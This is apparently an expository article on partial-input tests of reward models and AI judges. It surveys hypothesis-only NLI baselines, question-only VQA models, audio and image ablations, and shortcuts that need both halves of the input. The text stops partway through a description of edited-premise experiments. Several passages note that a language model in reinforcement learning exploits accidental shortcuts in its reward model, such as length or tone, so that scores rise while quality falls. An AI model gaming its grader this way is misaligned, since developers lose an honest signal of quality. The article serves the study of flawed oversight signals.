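# Partial-input tests of reward models and AI judges

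## What does a reward model or AI judge see, and what is a partial-input test?

Chatbot developers cannot read every response their chatbot produces, so they use other AI systems to grade the responses. These graders score each response as an answer to its prompt, which is the user's request and any earlier conversation. A sensible grade depends on both the prompt and the response, because "Madrid" is correct if the user asks for the capital of Spain but wrong if they ask for the capital of Peru. A partial-input test hides, replaces or scrambles part of the grader's input, most often the prompt, to find out whether the grade depends on that part.

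The graders come in two main kinds. A reward model is trained to take a prompt and a response and output a numerical score. An AI judge is a general-purpose language model given written instructions to rate a response or choose between two. When developers use a score or verdict from either to train, select or check an AI system, that score or verdict is an oversight signal.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

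Reward models for language models grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model toward goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as being helpful. Lambert (2025) describes the basic steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect people's preferences between responses and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model.

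The basic data are preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) gives a short example. The prompt is "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." The preferred response is "Dolphin and shark." The rejected response is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." The rejected response is accurate and reads more like a proper answer, but it names three animals, and a reader who hasn't seen the word "two" in the prompt can't tell why it was rejected.

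To collect such pairs, developers sample several responses from one or more language models and ask a person to compare them. Annotators sometimes rank more than two at once; Lambert reports that in OpenAI's InstructGPT project they ranked 4 to 9 responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that comparing responses is easier than scoring them, because a rater who can't say whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may still be confident about which of two is more accurate. AI judges and automatic checkers now supply many of the labels too. Whatever their source, the labels are opinions and contain errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that reasonable annotators disagree, and that an annotator may favour a longer response because it looks more helpful, or a confident one that is wrong.

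The usual reward model is a language model with a small extra layer at the end. The prompt and the response go in as one run of text, and the extra layer turns the model's internal state at the last token (the last word or word fragment) into a single number, $r(x, y)$, for prompt $x$ and response $y$. To fit that number to the preference pairs, developers borrow a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers response $y_c$ to response $y_r$ depend on the gap between their scores:

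$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The Bradley-Terry loss for one pair, with $y_c$ as the chosen response and $y_r$ as the rejected one, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives "Dolphin and shark" a score of 1.5 and the three-animal sentence a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, so the model puts a probability of $\sigma(1)$, or about 0.73, on the annotator's choice, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be about 0.27 and the loss about 1.31. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the average loss over many thousands of pairs. The push to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the other is nearly three times as strong when the scores are swapped.

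The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change it. More generally, *From Approximation to Emergence* proves that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. A score of 4 under one prompt and 2 under another therefore doesn't show that the first response is better.

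It helps to write the score as a sum:

$$r(x, y) = f(x) + g(y) + h(x, y)$$

Here $f$ depends on the prompt alone, $g$ on the response alone, and $h$ on how the two fit together. $f$ cancels out of the loss, leaving $g$ and $h$. If $g$ predicts the labels well by itself, training can reach a low loss with $h$ close to zero. A reward model with no $h$ would rank any two responses in the same order whatever the prompt.

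A reward model trained on ordinary preference data can ignore the prompt on many pairs with little loss of accuracy. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) observe in *RRM* that both responses in a pair are on topic, because a language model wrote both for that prompt. The training set therefore has no pair in which one response is a good answer to a different prompt.

Some reward models depart from this design. A pairwise model reads the prompt and both responses together and outputs "A" or "B". Reward models for mathematics often learn from solutions marked right or wrong instead of from pairs, and some of them score each step of a solution. Generative reward models write a critique before giving a score, so they differ little from AI judges. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trains both generative and conventional reward models.

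### AI judges and their inputs

A reward model learns its standard from labelled examples, whereas a judge is given one in words. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, define such an evaluator as a strong language model combined with a prompting strategy, so the same model with different instructions counts as a different judge. The instructions normally mention the user's request. For example, a template in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes the question "Does the response address the user's request?" Even with such an instruction, a judge can return the same verdict it would have returned without the request or the instruction to check it.

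Prompt and response are the core of the input, but both kinds of grader may receive more, and judges especially.

| Input | Reward model | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Conversation history | Yes, as part of the prompt | Yes, as part of the prompt |
| Responses | Usually one at a time; two in pairwise models | One for a rating, two for a comparison |
| Reference answer (a model answer to compare against) | Seldom | Often, for factual questions and mathematics |
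| Rubric (a list of criteria) | Seldom; the labels set the standard | Often |
| Image or audio | In multimodal models | In multimodal models |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving the judge a reference answer for factual tasks on which its own knowledge may be unreliable. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) gives the judge both a reference and a rubric for marking a single student's solution to a mathematics problem, with partial credit. Each row of the table is an input that an experimenter can remove. A judge that ignores the reference answer, or a multimodal reward model that ignores the picture, has the same kind of fault as one that ignores the prompt.

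### What the scores are for

In reinforcement learning, the language model in training writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring responses more likely. This repeats over thousands or even millions of batches. Best-of-n uses the same scores without any training: the system samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers also use the scores to filter data, keeping only high-scoring responses for later training. They use AI judges to score benchmarks too. In AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two widely used tests of chatbots, a language model decides which system answered better.

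These uses differ in how much harm a flaw in the signal can do. On a benchmark, a judge that favors long answers misranks some systems. In reinforcement learning, the same bias rewards the model for writing longer answers. Wu and colleagues stress that a language model in training will actively exploit whatever accidental patterns its reward model has learned, so that scores rise while quality falls. Checking the result with another automatic grader may not help. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) notes that developers use language models as stand-ins for human preference in both training and evaluation, and if the two graders share a bias, the second will also give high scores to the flawed answers.

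### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the data at hand without being what the label is meant to measure. Length is the standard example. If the longer response wins in 80% of pairs, as Liu and colleagues suppose, a reward model could reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. Another example is an overly agreeable tone, which Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. Both features are visible in the response alone, so a reward model can use them without seeing the prompt.

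A polished answer to the wrong question best illustrates the worry behind partial-input tests. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a set of these answers for *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models. They had a language model slightly alter a user's prompt, so that answers to the altered version would not address the original. In one example, the user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. One response gives the arguments on each side. The other three discuss the bombings' influence on post-war international relations, their long-term environmental effects, and the shift in American public opinion.

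All four read like competent short essays by the same writer. A grader that gives credit for fluency, clear structure and historical detail would score all four well, and in best-of-n with these candidates it would have about a one-in-four chance of picking the essay that answers the question. Reading the other three more closely would not reveal their fault, because it shows only when they are compared with the prompt. If such a grader supplied the reward in reinforcement learning, a language model could earn high scores by writing well about roughly the right subject.

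Garbled grammar and invented facts make a response worse under almost any prompt, and a good reward model should penalise both. So we should expect part of the score to depend on the response alone, but it is hard to tell how much of that part is legitimate.

### A test of the data and a test of the model

One way to look for prompt-independent preferences is to train a partial-input baseline, a new reward model that never sees the prompts. An experimenter removes the prompts from a set of preference pairs, fits a reward model $r(y)$ to the responses with the usual loss, and measures how often it scores the preferred response higher on held-out pairs. Guessing would be right half the time, so accuracy reliably above that means that the responses alone carry information about the labels. The method comes from question-only models in visual question answering and from work on language inference.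 *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) recounts how language inference researchers trained classifiers on only one of the two sentences that the task requires.

The alternative is a test-time ablation, which removes part of the input to a model that has already been trained. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, did this with reward models for mathematics. They removed the problem statement, kept the worked solution, and compared the resulting score, $r(\text{None}, y)$, with the solution's score when the problem was included. They also checked whether the candidate solutions to a problem stayed in the same order. For a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, the order is more informative than the scores, since removing the prompt may raise or lower every score together without changing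 any preference. How the prompt is removed also matters, because a blank prompt may be unlike anything in the model's training.

The same operation can be applied to a judge. In one test item by Zeng and colleagues, the question is what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. One response is a short sentence stating that there was an independence referendum. The other is a well-written paragraph about the region's location, language, economy and separatist movement, but it never mentions the vote. With the question blanked out, a judge has good reason to prefer the paragraph. If it prefers the paragraph both with and without the question, the question made no difference to its verdict on that item.

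A partial-input baseline tests a dataset, while a test-time ablation tests a particular model. Suppose two reward models are trained on the same pairs, and the longer response wins in 80% of them. One model has learned to count tokens, and the other has learned to check the response against the prompt. A partial-input baseline trained on those pairs will do well, but its accuracy can't distinguish the two models because neither is used in the experiment. Deleting the prompt at test time does distinguish them, because the token counter's rankings stay the same while the other model's change.

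Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, illustrate this with a human student. A student who practices on examples with the relevant context removed has to rely on whatever giveaways remain, but the same student may still learn to do the task properly from complete examples that contain those giveaways. A strong baseline therefore shows that a model trained on the full input could do well without using the prompt. Finding out whether it actually ignores the prompt requires an experiment on that model.

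The inference also fails in the other direction. A reward model may ignore prompts even though its preference data contain no usable shortcut, perhaps because it trained too briefly to learn anything subtler than giving well-written responses higher scores. The connection between the data and the model's behavior is even weaker for judges, because a general-purpose judge may never have trained on the preference pairs in question. In that case, a partial-input baseline helps show how useful the pairs are for testing the judge. If a model can score well on them without the prompts, a judge's high score is not evidence that it used the prompts.

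## What did hypothesis-only and question-only models reveal?

Partial-input baselines spread through research on natural language inference, a task that tests whether a model understands how one sentence relates to another. The model reads a premise and a hypothesis, then picks one of three labels. "Entailment" means the hypothesis must be true if the premise is true, "contradiction" that it must be false, and "neutral" that it could be either. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, gives the hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool." The label is entailment if the premise is "Two boys are swimming in the pool," neutral if it is "Two girls are playing basketball," and contradiction if it is "Two women are swimming in the pool."

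The hypothesis is the same each time, so a reader who never sees the premise should have to guess. In 2018 three research groups separately trained models on hypotheses alone. They chose the right label about two-thirds of the time on one of the field's most popular datasets.

### Labels without premises

That dataset was the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, which holds about 550,000 sentence pairs. Its three labels are almost equally common, so always guessing the most frequent one scores 34.3% on the test set. Tsuchiya's naive Bayes classifier, which mostly counts how often each word appears with each label, scored 63.3%. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reported 67.0% for fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighboring words. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural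 Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reported 69.0% for a neural network. Naive Bayes, the simplest method, came within six points of the neural network, which suggests that much of what gave away the labels was in individual words.

Poliak and colleagues ran the same test on ten datasets in all. The accuracies below are for each dataset's test set, except for MultiNLI, where they used the development set.

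| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Most frequent label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowdworkers, writing to order | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI | Crowdworkers, writing to order | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers, turned into statements | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| JOCI | Automatic text generators | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| SICK | Rules applied to existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
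| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| Add-one RTE | Adjectives added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Semantic Proto-Roles | Templates | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| FrameNet Plus | Words swapped for paraphrases | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Definite Pronoun Resolution | Pronouns replaced with nouns | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The hypothesis-only network was more accurate than always guessing the most frequent label on six of the ten datasets. On Semantic Proto-Roles, it also beat the best reported result from a model that saw the premises, which was 80.6%. On SICK, MPE and Add-one RTE, it did no better than guessing the most frequent label.

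SNLI and SICK are useful to compare because their sentences are so similar. Tsuchiya, who also found no gain on SICK, notes that both datasets came from the same collection of photo captions and share nearly all their vocabulary. He sees the main difference as who or what produced the hypotheses, since people wrote SNLI's and hand-made rules generated SICK's. But SICK also has only 4,500 training pairs, and a classifier may need more than that to learn weak patterns. Gururangan and colleagues cite work from 2014 in which negation and word overlap predicted SICK's labels well, so the lack of a gain here doesn't prove that SICK has no shortcuts.

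### How crowdworkers gave the labels away

Crowdworkers wrote SNLI's sentences by reading a photo caption and producing three new sentences, one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one definitely not true. People who do this hundreds of times develop habits. Gururangan and colleagues give an example in which the caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock. For the true sentence, the worker made the caption vaguer: "There are at least three people on a loading dock." For the sentence that might be true, the worker added that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family, which gives her a motive. For the false sentence, the worker added "not".

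Habits like these affect which words appear with each label. Poliak and colleagues calculated, for each word, how often the hypotheses containing it had each label. "Nobody" appeared 52 times, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" appeared 108 times, and 88% of those were contradictions, because the photos mostly show people doing things and the quickest way to contradict that is to say the person is sleeping. "Cat" also pointed to contradiction, probably because many of the photos show dogs. "Instrument" pointed to entailment because it is a more general word for something like a guitar, and "tall" pointed to neutral because it adds a detail that the caption didn't mention.

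Gururangan and colleagues also found that a hypothesis's length was a clue to its label. Half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral, and a similar share of those with five or fewer were entailments. Some workers had apparently written entailments by deleting words from the caption. The instructions may have caused some of these habits. Their example gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence for "Two dogs are running through a field", and both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of entailment.

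None of this makes any single example wrong. "Nobody is outside" does contradict a caption about a crowded beach, so someone checking examples one at a time would approve it. The pattern appears only across the thousands of examples used to train a classifier. Removing any one word wouldn't eliminate the pattern, because even the most predictive words are rare and the classifier combines many weak clues.

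Deleting the easy examples doesn't solve the problem either. Gururangan and colleagues explain that if a developer removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would remain mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and become a clue to those labels instead. They suggest balancing such words across the labels.

In two of the other datasets, the network could predict labels from hypotheses alone for different reasons. FrameNet Plus was created by automatic word substitution, which often produces bad grammar. When Poliak and colleagues read 50 hypotheses that their network had correctly labeled as not entailed, only 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of the 50 it had correctly labeled as entailed. In Semantic Proto-Roles, the network could label "Experts were sentient" as likely to be true and "The campaign was sentient" as likely to be false. Poliak and colleagues don't consider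 this use of world knowledge strictly an error, though it isn't inference from a premise. A partial-input score doesn't distinguish between these sources of accuracy.

Gururangan and colleagues also split the SNLI test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard examples, which it got wrong. One of the best models of the time, which read both the premise and the hypothesis, scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models relied heavily on clues in the hypothesis. The gap is consistent with that conclusion, but the hard examples may also be harder for someone who reads the premise carefully, and 72.7% is still far above chance.

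A later dataset, *Adversarial NLI* (2019), shows that a low hypothesis-only score is not enough to make a good test. People wrote its hypotheses in three rounds, and the hypotheses had to fool a current model. In the second and third rounds, a hypothesis-only version of the language model RoBERTa scored 42.6% and 41.5%, but RoBERTa with both sentences scored only 43.3% and 43.0%. Trained on the same data, the model with both sentences scored about 86% on MultiNLI, so *Adversarial NLI* attributes the small gap to test sets so hard that the premise barely helped.

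### The four-step procedure

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the method in four steps:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every example in the training set and the test set down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Test it on the reduced test set.

The third step gives the model a fair chance to find whatever the visible part contains, since a model trained on full examples might fail on a lone hypothesis simply because it has never seen one. The score should also be compared with a baseline, usually the accuracy of always giving the most frequent label. On Add-one RTE, that baseline scores 85.3%, exactly the same as the hypothesis-only model. As the title of Feng and colleagues' paper suggests, a seemingly poor partial-input score doesn't show that a dataset has no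 shortcuts, because some are visible only when both parts are present.

An earlier result, on the Story Cloze task, is closer to preference pairs than anything in language inference. In this task, a model reads a four-sentence story and chooses between two endings. Poliak and colleagues report that in 2017, Schwartz and colleagues got the best result of the time with a simple classifier that ignored the story and looked at the writing style of the two endings.

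Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, applied the idea to tasks in which a model answers a question about a passage. They scrambled one part of the input rather than deleting it, for example by pairing each passage with a random question, so that they could train existing models without redesigning them. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of small artificial puzzles, a model with no usable question scored above 50%. In a test made from children's books, a model given only the question predicted missing verbs slightly better than the same model given the passage as well (55.7% against 52.5%). Partial input lowered scores much more on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, where models must copy the answer out of the passage. Their score for word overlap with the right answer fell from 79.1 to 4.0 without a usable passage and to 14.8 without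 the question.

### Questions without pictures

Researchers who worked with images had met the problem earlier. In visual question answering, a model answers an ordinary-language question about a picture. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) introduced the task with a dataset of about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) described how predictable the answers were. "Tennis" was right for 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that began "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%. As with SNLI, the cause was how people had written the data. They could see the picture while writing their questions, so they asked about a clock tower only if there was one in view.

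A program that always answered "yes" scored 27.4%, and a network that saw only the question scored 48.2%. MCB, the model that won that year's competition, also used the picture and scored 60.4%.

Goyal and colleagues then built a second version of the dataset, VQA v2, in which most questions come with two similar pictures that have different answers. Crowdworkers saw a question, its answer and the 24 pictures most similar to the original, and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new picture. For 22% of the questions, the crowdworkers found no suitable picture. Questions about the color of a banana, for example, are hard to match because few photos show a banana that isn't yellow. When a question did have two pictures with different answers, a question-only model had to give the same answer for both,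 so it could get at most one right.

On the balanced data, the question-only network dropped to 43.0%, while MCB, the winning model, scored 59.1% after retraining on the same data. Access to the picture now added about 16 points, up from about 12 on the old data. A network that read both picture and question gave identical answers to the two pictures in 59.9% of pairs when trained on the old data and in 49.4% when trained on the new data.

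Balancing the data left some patterns in the answers, and because these were the same in the training and test sets, a model could still score better by learning them. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) therefore rearranged the questions into a new benchmark called VQA-CP, for "changing priors". They grouped questions with the same opening words and the same answer, such as "What color is the" with "white", and put each whole group into either the training set or the test set. In the version they made from the original dataset, the most common answer to "What sport" questions was "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

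The question-only network's accuracy fell from 43.0% on VQA v2 to 16.0% on the rearranged version. MCB, which also received the pictures, fell from 59.7% to 36.3%. A model that identified the sport or the color from the picture should have done much better. However, the rearranged version also requires answers that the model has never seen with that kind of question, which may be hard even for a model that uses the picture.

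### Beating the benchmark without looking

VQA-CP became the standard test for methods meant to make models use the image, and scores rose quickly. In 2020, two papers with three authors in common argued that much of this progress was not real.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, studied two methods that trained a network to base its answers on the parts of the picture that people considered relevant. The methods raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 40.1% to 48.2% and 49.1%. Accuracy was almost the same when the researchers trained the networks to use irrelevant parts of the picture (48.0% and 49.2%) or random parts (48.1% and 49.1%). The extra training had made the networks fit the training set less well, lowering their accuracy on it from 84% to between 70% and 76%. They lost some of the answer patterns they had learned from the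 training set, which don't hold in the VQA-CP test set. A crude penalty that pushed the scores of all answers toward zero, applied to 1% of the training examples, reached 48.9%.

There is some dispute about what this implies for the methods. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, objected that the usual evaluations assume the relevant object is present in the image data the network receives, which is often untrue. When they corrected for this, the methods worked much better in their experiments. This supports the idea of training models to look at the right place, but the earlier gains on VQA-CP remain poor evidence for it.

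In the other paper, *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) criticized the benchmark itself. They noted that answers common in VQA-CP's training set tend to be rare in its test set, and that most methods exploited this, knowingly or not. To measure how well a method could score by exploiting this alone, they wrote a program that ignores the image. It uses the first few words of the question to find the answers that went with them in training, then picks one at random, with rarer answers more likely to be chosen. It scored 83.3% on yes/no questions and 49.3% on number questions, better than any published method, but close to zero on all other questions.

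A simple test on held-out training data would have exposed the trick. When Teney and colleagues ran this test, the program scored 55.4% and 11.1%. Most researchers had instead retrained their methods on VQA v2 before testing them on ordinary questions. This hid the damage, because the answers in VQA v2 are balanced and the trick had little effect there. Many had also used the VQA-CP test set to choose their settings, since the benchmark had no separate validation set. A method could also get credit on VQA-CP for avoiding a shortcut, even if it didn't use the picture.

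### Current models without image, audio or question

Researchers still remove pictures and sounds from benchmarks, but they usually don't train a new model on the input that remains. Instead, they run the benchmark on an existing general-purpose model with the picture deleted. This is a test-time ablation, although its purpose is often to judge the benchmark. A high score shows that the questions can be answered without the picture. A low score is weaker evidence that they can't than it would be from a trained baseline, because the model wasn't trained on the dataset's patterns.

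The most thorough recent results concern sound. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, tested eight models that accept both audio and text on three benchmarks of audio understanding. These are the average accuracies on multiple-choice questions:

| Benchmark | Chance | Without audio | With audio | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 25.0% | 44.6% | 68.6% | 65.1% |
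| MMAR | 25.0% | 34.2% | 56.5% | 60.5% |
| MMAU-Pro | 25.9% | 36.0% | 50.0% | 72.1% |

One question asks for the source of the "moo" sound in a recording, which can be answered without hearing it. The last column overstates the problem, though, because a model that guessed at random would also keep more than a third of its score on MMAU. If we count only accuracy above chance, the models kept about 45% on MMAU, 29% on MMAR and 42% on MMAU-Pro. Scores without audio also varied widely between models. On MMAU, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 60.9%, while DeSTA-2.5 scored 28.1%, hardly better than guessing.

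Foo and colleagues also cut the recordings into two to five pieces and played the models one piece at a time. Of the questions that a model could answer only with audio, it answered about 96% correctly from at least one piece alone. Part of this is probably luck, since five random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer about three times in four. Music benchmarks have a similar weakness. *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Zang and colleagues in which text-only models scored well on questions about music.

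Some new image benchmarks are much harder to answer without the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) generated questions from images, and six open models scored 34 to 61 percentage points lower on the basic version of each question when the image was missing. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 522 tasks with the pictures and videos removed. The model passed 67 of them at least once in three attempts but only 4 all three times, so most of its successes were lucky guesses.

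Repeating the test helps separate luck from clues in the wording, and the benchmark has examples of both. One question asks which side of a player the puck passed on, and the blind model guessed right. Another asks what process created the muddy channel that rescue workers are clearing, and what visible evidence supports the answer. The words "muddy channel" and "rescue workers" suggest a flood. The model answered that a flood had created the channel, then described exposed roots and broken logs that it could not have seen.

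Some tests also remove the question. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) includes a condition where the model gets neither the picture nor the question and must choose the most plausible answer option. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark of questions about images, removes the question but keeps the picture and the options. The idea comes from Balepur and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that language models can reach considerable accuracy on multiple-choice tests from the options alone.

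A model that scores well when shown only the answer options may be using giveaways in how people wrote the wrong answers, but it may also be making a sensible inference about the question. If the options are Lima, Quito, Bogotá and Madrid, the question probably asks for a South American capital, so the model can rule out Madrid. Similarly, an AI judge that compares two responses without the prompt can look for the better-written one, or it can infer the likely prompt from the responses and judge them against that.

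## What does the result say about a model that sees everything?

Developers usually care about models that see complete examples, both in training and in use. A low hypothesis-only score does not prove that the data have no shortcuts, nor does a high score prove that models trained on the data ignore the premise.

### Shortcuts that need both halves of the input

Suppose each premise and each hypothesis in a dataset has a stray mark, either 0 or 1, and the label depends only on whether the two marks match. All four combinations of marks are equally common.

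| Mark in the premise | Mark in the hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Entailment |
| 0 | 1 | Contradiction |
| 1 | 0 | Contradiction |
| 1 | 1 | Entailment |

Someone who sees only a 1 in the hypothesis learns nothing, because half of those examples are entailments and half are contradictions. The premise's mark is just as useless alone. With $a$ for the premise's mark and $b$ for the hypothesis's mark:

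$$P(\text{entailment} \mid a) = P(\text{entailment} \mid b) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad P(\text{entailment} \mid a, b) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = b \\ 0 & \text{if } a \neq b \end{cases}$$

A hypothesis-only baseline and a premise-only baseline would both score 50%, the same as guessing, but a model that sees both marks can score 100% without understanding either sentence.

Feng and colleagues built datasets like this out of SNLI. In the simplest one, they made three copies of every example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of that label. "Animals are outdoors" appeared once as an entailment, once as a contradiction and once as neutral, so no hypothesis-only model could beat chance. A model that also read the premise could label every example correctly. A premise-only baseline would expose this trick, so they also made a version that splits the label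 across both sentences. Each premise contains the code word A, C or E, and each hypothesis contains B, D or F. A with B means entailment, A with F means contradiction, and A with D means neutral. C and E also have one partner for each label. If the code words are the entire input, a model that sees only the premise or only the hypothesis can't beat chance.

Real datasets have subtler patterns of this kind. On the ordinary SNLI data, a classifier that Feng and colleagues built on the language model BERT scored 88.28% with both sentences and 70.10% with the hypothesis alone. When they added the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis, accuracy rose to 74.6%. This 4.5-point gain equals 15% of the "hard" examples, those the hypothesis-only model had got wrong.

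In one of these examples, the premise describes a boy smiling at the camera, and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying." The hypothesis-only model predicted entailment, while the model also given the word "camera" correctly predicted contradiction. Feng and colleagues looked up the training examples whose representations in each model were closest to this one's. For the hypothesis-only model, these were examples in which a boy was crying, while for the model given the noun, they were other premises ending in "camera", paired with hypotheses about crying children, and all were contradictions. They count this as a shortcut because a person who read only the word "camera" wouldn't conclude that nobody was crying. Some of the gain may be more legitimate, though. In their other example, the noun is "train" and the hypothesis says that a boy is playing with toys, and a train that a boy plays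 with is usually a toy.

Preference data could contain the same kind of pattern. If annotators tended to prefer whichever response repeated more of the prompt's wording, a baseline given only the responses couldn't detect the repetition and might score near chance. A reward model given the prompt could use it to count repeated words without checking whether the response answers the prompt.

In visual question answering, most of the simple patterns that predict answers seem to need both the question and the picture. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) listed the words in each VQA v2 question and the objects that a detector found in each picture, then searched for combinations that predicted the answer. The search produced about 1.12 million rules, and roughly 90% of them combined words with objects. One such rule answers "tennis" whenever the question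 contains "what" and "sport" and the picture contains a racket. It was right for 98% of the 667 training examples it matched, but it fails when someone asks what sport the field in the background is for and the answer is soccer.

Dancette and colleagues then collected 63,298 validation questions for which every matching rule gave the wrong answer. UpDown, a standard model at the time, scored 63.5% on the whole validation set and 33.9% on these questions. ViLBERT, which had trained on more data, fell from 67.8% to 39.2%. Unusual questions may be harder even for a model that takes no shortcuts, so shortcuts may not explain the whole drop. Single rules give more direct evidence. One rule predicts "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the picture contains a skateboard. It matched 31 validation questions, and both models answered "skateboarding" every time,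 including the four times it was wrong. A question-only model never gave that answer. But the researchers chose this rule from a very large set because it matched the models' answers so closely, which means it doesn't show how common such behavior is.

A dataset can pass a partial-input test because its builders used the test to make it. The builders of SWAG, a multiple-choice test of common sense, picked wrong answers that a group of simple classifiers could not identify as wrong. Some of those classifiers saw only part of the input. BERT then solved the full task easily. Feng and colleagues conclude that this method may produce data just hard enough to defeat the baselines used to build it.

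Testing an existing model without the picture can miss patterns in the text. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, gave a text-only model the multiple-choice questions from VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, and from MMStar, whose makers had selected questions that need the picture. The model gave the right option an average probability of 25.5% on VSI-Bench and 24.2% on MMStar, so the two benchmarks looked about equally hard to answer from text alone. The researchers then trained the model on four-fifths of each benchmark and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every question had been tested. The averages rose to 39.1% on VSI-Bench and 29.5% on MMStar. VSI-Bench's questions come from templates, and their answers follow patterns that a model can learn. For example, in questions about the order in which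 objects appear, certain objects tend to come at certain positions.

### Premises edited to change the answer

High partial-input baselines remain common. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), three language models wrote hypotheses in place of SNLI's crowdworkers, and hypothesis-only classifiers scored 86% to 96% on them.

Srikanth and Rudinger tested whether models trained on data with shortcuts ignore the premise. They used RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million parameters, and two datasets, SNLI and δ-NLI. Each δ-NLI example has a premise, a hypothesis that may or may not be true, and a third sentence that makes the hypothesis more or less likely. The model has to label the third sentence as a strengthener or a weakener. For instance, if the premise is that a man is sitting in a dim restaurant and the hypothesis is that he is eating, "He is browsing a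 menu" is a weakener.

They trained one version of the model on complete examples and another on only the last sentence, which is the hypothesis in SNLI and the added sentence in δ-NLI. On SNLI, the partial-input version scored 70% and the full-input version 91%. On the part of δ-NLI built from SNLI, the scores were 65% and 82%. The full-input models were also generally more confident in the right label. This suggests that they used the context, but when the last sentence gives away the answer, they could still get it right through a shortcut.

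For their main experiment, Srikanth and Rudinger therefore chose items that the partial-input model, or a simple classifier based on short word sequences, had labeled correctly. They rewrote the context to make a different label correct and left the last sentence unchanged. In one SNLI example, the premise describes a little girl walking an ox in a lush green field, and the hypothesis is that she is riding her ox in a desert. In the edited premise, she sits on an ox carrying her through the middle of the Sahara, so the label changes from contradiction to entailment. A model that relied on the hypothesis would still answer "contradiction".

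They edited 300 examples from each dataset. One of them wrote the edits, and the other labeled the results without seeing the old or intended label. Their agreement was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 on SNLI and 0.76 on the other dataset, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The full-input models, which had not trained on any edited examples, scored as follows.

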